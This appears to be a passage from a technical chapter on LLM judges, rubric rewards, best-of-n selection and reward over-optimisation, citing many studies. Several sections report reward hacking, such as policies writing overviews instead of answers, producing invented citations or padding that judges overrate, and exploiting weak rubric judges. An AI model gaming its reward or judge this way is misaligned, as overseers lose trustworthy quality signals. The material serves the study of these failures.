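A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points over a plain judge, and together they added 12. Much of the improvement can therefore come from giving the judge a description or example of what a good answer contains, even without a rubric.

The HealthBench results don't show that doctors or patients would prefer the new answers. HealthBench grades answers by rubric, as the training did, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini was the grader for both. A policy that learned to mention many checkable points, in wording that GPT-4o-mini accepts, could score higher on both without giving better advice. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its answers are multiple choice, but that also makes it weak evidence about long answers. A blind comparison by physicians would have been stronger evidence.

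Later results suggest that a model can have a high rubric score but much weaker knowledge. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's published score of 67.2. The version they trained on science rubrics reached 58.5% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5.

### Where the criteria come from

Experts are the most obvious source of criteria, but their time is expensive and each question needs its own list. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human-written criteria for the specific question were better than broader ones at separating good responses from bad ones, so an expert can't expect one list for all insurance memos to work as well.

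A reference answer can reduce this work, because the expert writes or approves one good answer instead of a list of criteria, and a model writes the rubric from that answer. In the table above, the physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics made this way. But the rubric may include incidental features of the reference answer. If the reference memo argues from the policy's wording, its rubric may penalise an equally sound memo that argues from case law.

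Li and colleagues drew criteria from several answers to build a dataset of about 110,000 questions with rubrics:

1. A model writes criteria while looking at an answer to the question, following general principles such as clarity and checking one thing at a time.
2. The system merges the lists written by several models, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.
3. A model studies two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an excellent answer exceptional. A check that code is correct might become a check that it handles edge cases efficiently.

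They also wrote new rubrics for the questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* and trained the same policy on both versions. The new rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. Some of this gain probably came from the newer models that helped write the rubrics, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In a separate test of the method's parts, adding the third step improved HealthBench by 1.2 points and another medical test by 3.9. Comparing strong answers can't reveal an issue missing from all of them, such as a defence that no model raised.

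Models can learn criteria from preference data, without experts or reference answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a system trained on pairs of answers with a recorded choice. One 8-billion-parameter model writes a rubric for the prompt, and another, the judge, uses it to choose between the answers. The two models train alternately, with the judge first in each round because constantly changing rubrics would make its training signal noisier. While the rubric writer is fixed, the judge gets a reward for matching the recorded choice, plus a format reward for addressing every criterion. The rubric writer then trains with the judge fixed, and gets a reward if its rubric leads the judge to the recorded choice.

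Rubric-ARM, which uses reinforcement learning to train a rubric writer and a judge together, averaged 74.8 on benchmarks made up mostly of chat and instruction following. A model of the same size without this training, prompted to write rubrics and apply them, averaged 58.9. Rubric-RM, which trains the writer and judge separately, averaged 70.1. It was trained only to imitate examples, so reinforcement learning rather than joint training may explain part of the difference between the two systems.

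The rewards in Rubric-ARM depend on the raters' recorded choices being good. If raters favour long answers, a criterion that rewards length will help the judge match their choices. A lawyer can at least read such a criterion and delete it, which she can't do with the same bias inside a preference reward model.

Developers can also take criteria from court judgments or update them during training, as later sections describe.

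### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with reward models that output a single number. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had small models write answers of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter model then listed the ways these answers could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The same model scored new answers on each item 25 times, and the team averaged the scores. When code could check an item, such as the number of commas, they included a short program's result in the average.

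The team used the scores to decide which of two answers was better, then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely without sampling new answers during training. They used the same procedure with two reward models, and with the large model giving one overall score.

The table shows four of the five tests. FollowBench measures how often an answer satisfies every constraint in the prompt, and InFoBench measures the share of requirements it satisfies. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give win rates in general conversation, adjusted for style or length.

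| Training signal | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Large model, overall score | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Large model, checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist was best on the two tests of detailed instructions, but Skywork was better in general conversation, so the paper's title overstates the result. On the fifth test, IFEval, both reward models lowered strict accuracy, while the checklist barely changed it (72.6% against 72.5%). The two tests where the checklist was best also consist of requirements much like checklist items, which raises the same concern as grading HealthBench by rubric.

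The last two rows are the best evidence for splitting a judgement, because they use the same judge and adding the checklist improved every result. Even with the checklist, the judge was less accurate than the Skywork reward model at choosing between answers on the reasoning part of the original RewardBench, scoring 88.5 to Skywork's 98.1. This is another case in which benchmark accuracy did not predict the benefit of training.

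The trained policy scored 72.8 on FollowBench instead of 75.3 when the large model wrote checklists from the instruction without seeing any answers. In early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, a form of reward hacking covered in a later section, so the team added to every checklist an item requiring a direct answer in a suitable tone.

### Criteria read alone and in a list

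Splitting a judgement helps only if the judge gets the smaller questions right. Li and colleagues measured how well models agreed with people on 940 criteria. A 7-billion-parameter model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, and models with 30 billion parameters or more reached 0.74 to 0.80. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 verdicts about single criteria. GPT-4o, by then an old model but still a common choice of judge, scored only 56% on the hard subset. Judges were more accurate when they checked one criterion at a time than when they checked the whole list at once.

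Checking criteria one at a time takes many model calls. With 7.5 criteria per answer, a training run the size of R1-Zero's would need about 40 million. Putting the whole rubric into one prompt would avoid most of these calls, but it can change the verdicts.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton measured this change in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026). They simplified OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour into 57 rules and had six judge models check 500 conversations against them. Each judge gave a verdict on every rule, both when shown that rule alone and when shown all 57 together. The team repeated every judgement five times.

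In one conversation, a parent asked whether it was safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The assistant named a dose and said it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. One rule prohibits regulated advice, such as medical advice. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given this rule alone, but no violation of any rule when given the full list.

Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a statistically significant change in how often the judge found a violation. In almost all of these cases, judges found fewer violations with the full list. Many of the largest changes were for rules about style, such as being warm or concise, but judges also became more lenient about rules that the specification treats as binding, including one on preventing imminent harm.

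Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's overall verdict on a list of rules with the verdict implied by judging each rule separately, counting the list as broken if any rule was. The two disagreed in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. The disagreement arose because the judges reached different verdicts on individual rules when judging them together, not because they combined those verdicts wrongly. When a judge wrote a verdict on every rule in one response, its overall verdict was almost always consistent with them.

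Finding fewer violations with the longer list does not necessarily mean worse judgement, because the team had no correct verdicts to compare with. Checking rules separately can also produce false objections, which add up over 57 rules as they do over repeated analyses of a proof. *RubricEval* suggests, however, that separate verdicts are usually more accurate, at least for instruction following.

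The Princeton team tested several remedies:

- Requiring the judge to write a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict reduced disagreement for three of the six models and increased it for two.
- Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, with GRPO helped more. The reward was higher when its verdict on the full list matched its separate verdicts. Disagreement fell from 70.9% to 37.5% on new conversations, and only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules changed.
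- A system called RuleForge rewrote the rules while the judge stayed the same. One part searched for ambiguous conversations and another revised the rules to settle them. The two best versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent, while making 4.0% inconsistent. Both versions added instructions about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

Adding priorities does not always help, though. When the team restored the original specification's ranking of rules, disagreement fell for three judges and rose for two. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that criteria in one prompt interfere with one another. They trained a judge so that its reasoning about the whole list agrees with its verdicts on single criteria.

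Liao and colleagues did not train a policy with either kind of verdict. A uniform rise in scores would not affect GRPO, but the judges became much more lenient about some rules than others. In a rubric, this would have the same effect as a hidden reduction in the weights of the criteria judged more leniently. Implicit aggregation gave the best results in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but it carries this risk because it puts the whole rubric into one prompt.

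### What a total leaves out

When criterion scores are summed, small merits can outweigh a fatal error. One medical question in *Rubrics as Rewards* is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the problem too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. Their training weights add up to 5.3.

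An answer that applies the formula, repeats the patient's details correctly and recommends all 780 units at once could earn 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7 points, a reward of 0.32. An answer that just says "about 150" would earn 1.0 point, a reward of 0.19. Explicit aggregation could therefore train the policy towards the dangerous answer.

The dose criterion would need a weight above 4.3, more than all the other criteria combined, to guarantee that an answer with the wrong dose never outscores one with the right dose. A developer could instead set the reward to zero whenever an answer fails a critical criterion, but a group in which every answer fails it would then provide no training signal for GRPO. A judge that reads the whole rubric might give the dose the most weight, which may be one reason implicit aggregation did better.

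Smaller changes to the weights may have little effect. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the HealthBench score was 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the additional criteria seem to have been more useful than the labels.

Separate criteria can also miss conflicts between parts of an answer. A memo might attribute the insured person's death to choking on one page and to an existing illness on another, and so meet two criteria with incompatible claims. Li and colleagues require each criterion to be independent and to check only one thing, which makes grading easier but misses such conflicts unless someone writes a criterion for them. A rubric's author could add a criterion for whether the memo's conclusion follows from its finding on the cause of death, but grading it would require more of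 the legal judgement that the rubric was supposed to make unnecessary.

A vague criterion such as "analyses the contract well" leaves the judge to decide what good analysis is, which is the original hard question. "Identifies who must prove that the death was accidental" gives it something specific to look for. Even a specific criterion can be confusing if it describes a fault. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric is that the answer "does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidosis too quickly, so a judge that reads it literally would mark it as met when the warning is missing. A pitfall in one of the science rubrics is worded as something the answer "must not" assume, so a judge would mark it as met when the answer avoids the assumption. If the formula treats both pitfalls in the same way, it rewards one of the two mistakes.

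Such confusion might help explain why pitfalls have been of little use in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing them did not change the HealthBench score. Li and colleagues scored 66.2 on HealthBench with positive criteria alone and 63.2 when they added penalties for faults. They attribute the drop to the grader's low accuracy in judging negative criteria.

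## Choosing among answers with an imperfect judge

Every judge described so far sometimes accepts a bad answer or rejects a good one. Best-of-n uses the judge to pick one of the policy's n answers, without further training. Its success depends on both how often the policy writes a good answer and how accurate the judge is.

### Why more samples may not help

Suppose a judge only accepts or rejects memos, and the user gets a random accepted one. The judge accepts 90% of good memos and 10% of bad ones. If 100 of 1,000 memos are good, the judge accepts 90 good memos and 90 bad ones, so the user has a 50% chance of getting a good one. On a harder question, where only 10 of 1,000 are good, the judge accepts 9 good memos and 99 bad ones. The user's chance of getting a good one falls to about 8%, although the judge's error rates haven't changed.

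Writing more memos doesn't raise this share, because the accepted good and bad memos increase in the same proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula:

chance that the chosen answer is good = share of accepted answers that are good × chance that the judge accepts at least one answer

Only the second factor grows with the number of samples. For the harder question, the formula gives these results:

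| Memos written | At least one is good | The chosen one is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 8.3% |

When there is only one memo, using the judge does slight harm, because it can reject a good memo and leave the user with nothing. Iyengar found a larger loss on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repairs. When an agent made one attempt per problem, discarding the repairs that a judge scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

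The formula assumes that the judge's errors on different answers to the same question are independent, but real answers often share mistakes. If most memos misread the same clause and the judge misses that mistake, it may accept nearly all the bad memos on that question. On another question it may reject nearly all of them, so an average false-acceptance rate of 10% would not be accurate for either question.

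Questions also differ in difficulty, so an answer that the judge accepts only after many rejections deserves extra suspicion. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined accepted answers to mathematical problems. Accepted answers were wrong more often on problems that had needed more attempts, and language-model judges underestimated how often.

The harm from a wrong answer can also exceed the benefit of a right one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigned a benefit of 1 to a correct program and a penalty of up to 8 to a faulty one that passed its tests. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of samples was zero. If 8% of accepted memos are good, as above, the judge accepts 11 bad memos for every good one, so a firm loses on average if a bad memo costs it more than one-eleventh of what it gains from a good one.

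Best-of-n picks the top-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one, which changes the limit but doesn't remove it. As n grows, the chance that the chosen answer is good approaches the share of good answers among those with the highest scores. Suppose again that 1% of memos are good, and that 20% of good memos and 0.1% of bad ones get the top score. About 67% of the top-scoring memos are then good. If 5% of bad memos get the top score instead, perhaps because the judge gives high scores to confident citations, only about 4% of the top-scoring memos are good. A later section gives the laws relating such over-optimised scores to KL divergence.

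*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that reward-model selection and majority voting both stopped improving before 100 samples, while the chance that at least one answer was right kept rising. Iyengar describes a case where the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43% on MATH problems, although the samples included a right answer for 98% of them.

### Scores across prompts and within one prompt

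Developers often validate a judge by checking how well its scores correlate with reference scores over a whole dataset. This correlation reflects both how well the judge separates prompts with generally better answers from prompts with worse ones, and how well it picks out the best answer to a given prompt. Best-of-n uses only the second ability, because it compares answers to the same prompt.

In this invented example, the judge has only the first:

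| Memo | Real quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tax question, memo A | 90 | 80 |
| Tax question, memo B | 80 | 90 |
| Insurance question, memo A | 30 | 20 |
| Insurance question, memo B | 20 | 30 |

The correlation over all four memos is 0.95, yet the judge picks the worse memo both times.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four plausible answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and the reference scores came with the released data. The main measure was recovery:

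recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) ÷ (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

Recovery is 0% if the judge does no better than chance and 100% if it always picks the best answer. The correlation was 0.47 over the whole dataset but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and recovery was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

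One cause was that differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Another was that GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores. It gave the same score to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, and in 99% of cases at least two answers tied for first place, so the choice between them was random.

An easier test would have hidden the problem. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at separating the plausible answers. Results also depended heavily on the judge. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%, compared with 0.23 and 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B.

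The main benchmark compared answers from different models and system prompts, whereas best-of-n usually samples one policy repeatedly. A pilot with repeated samples from one model, judged by GPT-4.1-mini, had a higher overall correlation (0.70) but a recovery of only 2.2%. The pilot covered just 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable. The reference scores are also imperfect, and some apparent failures may be errors in those scores.

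### Comparing answers directly

A judge that scores two memos 85 may still be able to pick the better one. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers. Having GPT-5 compare the answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both recovery figures.

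The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, in which the judge compared every answer with every other. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% for comparisons and 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. Both samples are small, and GPT-5's separate scores did far better here than in the main benchmark, so it is unclear which result is more typical. A user would have to test both methods on the intended task.

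Comparing every pair also takes many more comparisons as n grows, from 120 for 16 answers to 4,950 for 100. A knockout tournament needs only n − 1, but *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) notes that the result depends on which answers meet first. One error can also eliminate the best answer. If the judge picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, the best of 16 wins all four rounds only 41% of the time. Repeating a comparison may not help, because the judge can make the same error again.

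Repeated scoring, which improved DeepSeek-GRM's verdicts, can also break ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% and raised Landesberg's accuracy measure from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers when their scores were close gave 87% of that gain with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

### Pooling several weak judges

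Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measure the share of questions for which the sample contains a right answer but a wrong one is chosen. Their system, Weaver, reduces this share by combining up to 33 reward models and prompted language models, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

Weights matter because a plain average counts every judge's verdict equally, even though some judges are much better than others at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by nine, whereas the factor is only 1.2 for a judge that accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones.

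Weaver estimates these rates mostly without labels:

1. It converts every score to accept or reject, and drops judges whose verdicts are too one-sided to be informative.
2. It estimates the overall share of right answers from a few labelled questions, typically five to ten.
3. It looks for acceptance rates that would explain how often each pair of judges agrees. If errors are independent, reliable judges agree with one another more often than unreliable ones do.
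4. It combines the verdicts on each answer into a probability that the answer is right, and picks the answer with the highest probability.

The table gives average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 answers to each question. The last column applies the recovery formula to these averages, using the first answer as the random choice.

| Selection method | Right answers | Recovery |
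|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 0% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
| Majority vote on the final answer | 72.2% | 16% |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 72.7% | 18% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% | 100% |

Running so many judges takes a lot of compute, so the team trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. This model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

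These tests have short answers that a program can check, and most are multiple choice, so some of the 100 answers may be right by luck. The results also may not carry over to other samples. Iyengar applied Weaver's released scores to answers from a slightly older Llama model. On mathematics, choosing answers by these scores was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when choosing by the individual judges' verdicts. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% for a single judge call per answer.

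### Why pooling fails when judges share errors

Suppose 10% of memos are good, and a judge accepts 90% of good memos and 10% of bad ones. A memo it accepts has a 50% chance of being good. If a second judge with the same rates and independent errors also accepts the memo, the chance rises to 90%. If the second judge always repeats the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 50%, but a calculation that assumes independence still gives 90%. Shared errors can also distort Weaver's weights, because two judges that make the same mistakes agree often and so look reliable.

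Researchers summarise this loss with an effective number of votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from a panel of independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Methods that gave better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting,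 even when they had the correct answers. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be defensible readings.

More capable judges can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three provided about 1.4 effective votes. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones had 3.8 effective votes but a lower majority-vote accuracy (91.5% against 93.3%). On a safety dataset where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

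A panel of judges can be useful even when it provides few effective votes. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they still outperformed every individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

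Extra votes help selection only if they increase the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge chosen at random from a pool of eight. On MATH problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, and the extra verdicts barely changed the results. On GPQA, the extra verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved selection by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

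### What to measure before trusting a judge

A user can check for these problems with a small set of answers labelled by experts. The set should have several answers per question, all from the policy that will be used, so that obvious failures don't flatter the judge. The most useful measurements are:

- **Acceptance rates.** How often does the judge accept good and bad answers, and what share of answers are good? These should be measured separately for easy and hard questions, since judge accuracy often varies with difficulty.
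- **Recovery at the planned n.** How much better is the judge's choice than a random one, and how often do answers tie for first place? Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, but this is a rough guide from one dataset.
- **Shared errors.** Which wrong answers do several judges accept, and does the panel beat its best member? Each question should count once in a significance test. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a difference was significant only because the test treated every judge's vote as independent evidence.
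- **Useful uncertainty.** Can the judge identify the questions that an expert should check? When Landesberg allowed expert-quality labels for a quarter of the prompts, checking those with the closest top scores captured 5% of the possible gain over checking prompts at random. Checking those where the judge gave the widest range for its own score captured 26%.

Labelling four memos for each of 50 questions would cost about $3,200 at the $16 per judgement reported for *JudgmentBench*. If 20 of the 200 memos were good and the judge accepted 18 of them, its true acceptance rate for good memos could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If it also accepted 18 of the 180 bad memos, its true acceptance rate for bad memos could plausibly be from about 6% to 15%. With that second range alone, the share of accepted memos that are good could be from 40% to 61%. The real uncertainty is wider because memos on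 the same question tend to share faults.

Choosing between set-ups takes less precision than predicting their accuracy, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change their order. Iyengar used labelled samples from half the tasks in each benchmark to choose the number of samples, the models and the amount of judging. On the other half, the best version of his method came within 0.7 points of the best choice in hindsight.

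The measurements have to be repeated when the policy changes, because a stronger policy can write wrong answers that are harder to reject. In Iyengar's analysis of a programming benchmark, 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

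## What happens to quality when a model is trained against a judge

A judge that looks accurate in a test can do much worse as a training signal, because training changes the answers it has to score. Suppose 2% of a policy's memos contain confident but invented citations, and the judge scores these memos one point higher than honest ones. The judge makes this mistake on only 2% of a random sample of memos, but training makes high-scoring memos more likely. The formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy implies that light training (β = 1) raises the share of memos with invented citations to 5%. Heavier training (β = 4) raises it to 53%, so the same judge then overrates more than half of the memos it scores.

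Best-of-n also favours answers that the judge overrates, but it can only choose among answers that the starting policy writes. After thousands of updates, a trained policy can write answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

Training a model against a judge can lead to reward hacking, where the judge's score rises but real quality doesn't. This can happen even if the model has no information about the judge, because each update reinforces whatever scored well.

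A policy can earn undeserved reward when the judge makes an error, such as accepting an invented citation as real, or when the judge applies the criteria correctly but they omit something important, such as whether a memo is readable. A more accurate judge would catch the invented citation but would still ignore readability, because the criteria don't include it.

### The rise and fall of the reference score

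Measuring how quality changes during optimisation requires reference scores for a huge number of answers, so human raters are too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they optimised answers against a small model's score (the proxy) and scored the results with the large model (the reference).

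The proxy score kept rising, while the reference score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the reference score well, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gain in reference score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in reference score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts this. Both depend on the judge and on the method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from the number of answers alone:

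KL divergence = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a ÷ (2b), where the gain is a² ÷ (4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b × log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a ÷ b − 1), where the gain is b × d.

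The table shows an example with invented constants. For best-of-n, a = 1 and b = 0.25, and for reinforcement learning, a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. A gain of 1 is one standard deviation of the reference scores.

| KL divergence | Answers needed for best-of-n | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.17 |
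| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | – | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 400 | – | – | 0.02 |

With these constants, sampling 60,000 answers per question gives a worse result than sampling 147. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence at which its gain peaks, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 7.4 times. These ratios hold for any values of a and b.

A KL divergence of 10 is too much for best-of-n here and too little for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to damage it. Developers therefore can't apply a safe limit for one method to the other. They also can't use the proxy score to find where quality peaks, because the score keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

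### Why the reference score turns down

Gao and colleagues give different explanations for the two constants. Part of any judge's score is random error, so selecting high scores also selects errors that raise the score. If quality and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in proxy score, but it can't make quality fall, because higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

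They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may learn that longer is always better. It would then score a 20-page memo above a 10-page one, even if the extra pages only repeat the first ten. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

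Larger judges had a smaller b, so quality fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but judges of every size were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. A larger policy started from a higher reference score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

The KL penalty, which is part of GRPO, did not improve the reference score reached at a given KL divergence. Its effect was similar to stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

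Because a reward model stood in for people, the curves could look different for human raters. The large and small reward models came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. The set-up also leaves out raters' own mistakes, so quality as an expert would judge it might peak earlier than these curves imply. Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate their judge deliberately, which theirs were not.

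Training without a separate judge doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested direct preference optimisation and two related methods, which train the policy directly on pairs of answers. Their policies summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. The policies' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, policies did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, got worse almost immediately.

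### How much a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they found no simple rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one:

largest possible gain is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

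The rule comes from a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of n such draws is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so nobody can use them to find an answer better than the best of those 2M. The limit on KL divergence also limits the gain, to √(2K) standard deviations, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

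Extra comparisons therefore have sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The allowed KL divergence should also grow with log M, so training the judge on ten times as many comparisons justifies raising it by about 2.3. Letting the KL divergence exceed this limit can't raise the ceiling and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

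The team tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. They used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by this model to train judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each judge then chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each number of answers, the team averaged the reference model's scores for the judge's choices, and they recorded the highest average.

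For the smallest judge, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a line in log M explained 99.0%, and a line in M explained 57.1%. The first two are too close to show which is right. For the larger judges, the square root fit better by a small but statistically significant margin. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were randomly wrong, though the fit was slightly worse.

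This helps developers think about where the peak should lie, but it is not yet a tested rule for reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and only imitated reinforcement learning, by giving more weight to high-scoring answers from the starting policy. No policy in their experiments could learn to write new kinds of answer, and training is most likely to mislead a judge when it produces such answers. They also used no human raters, and real answers to a prompt did not follow the bell curve exactly.

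### When the judge credits what is missing

Each criterion in a rubric covers a narrow question, which might make rubrics safer than a single score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 scientific prompts. They used rubrics from the dataset that Li and colleagues built.

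In each field, one policy was trained against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other training settings the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in training, provided the reference verdicts. It applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between its verdicts and the training judge's came from the judging and not from the criteria.

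The team checked each policy on 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. A criterion was newly credited if the training judge marked it as met at this check but had not done so at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new gains that the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

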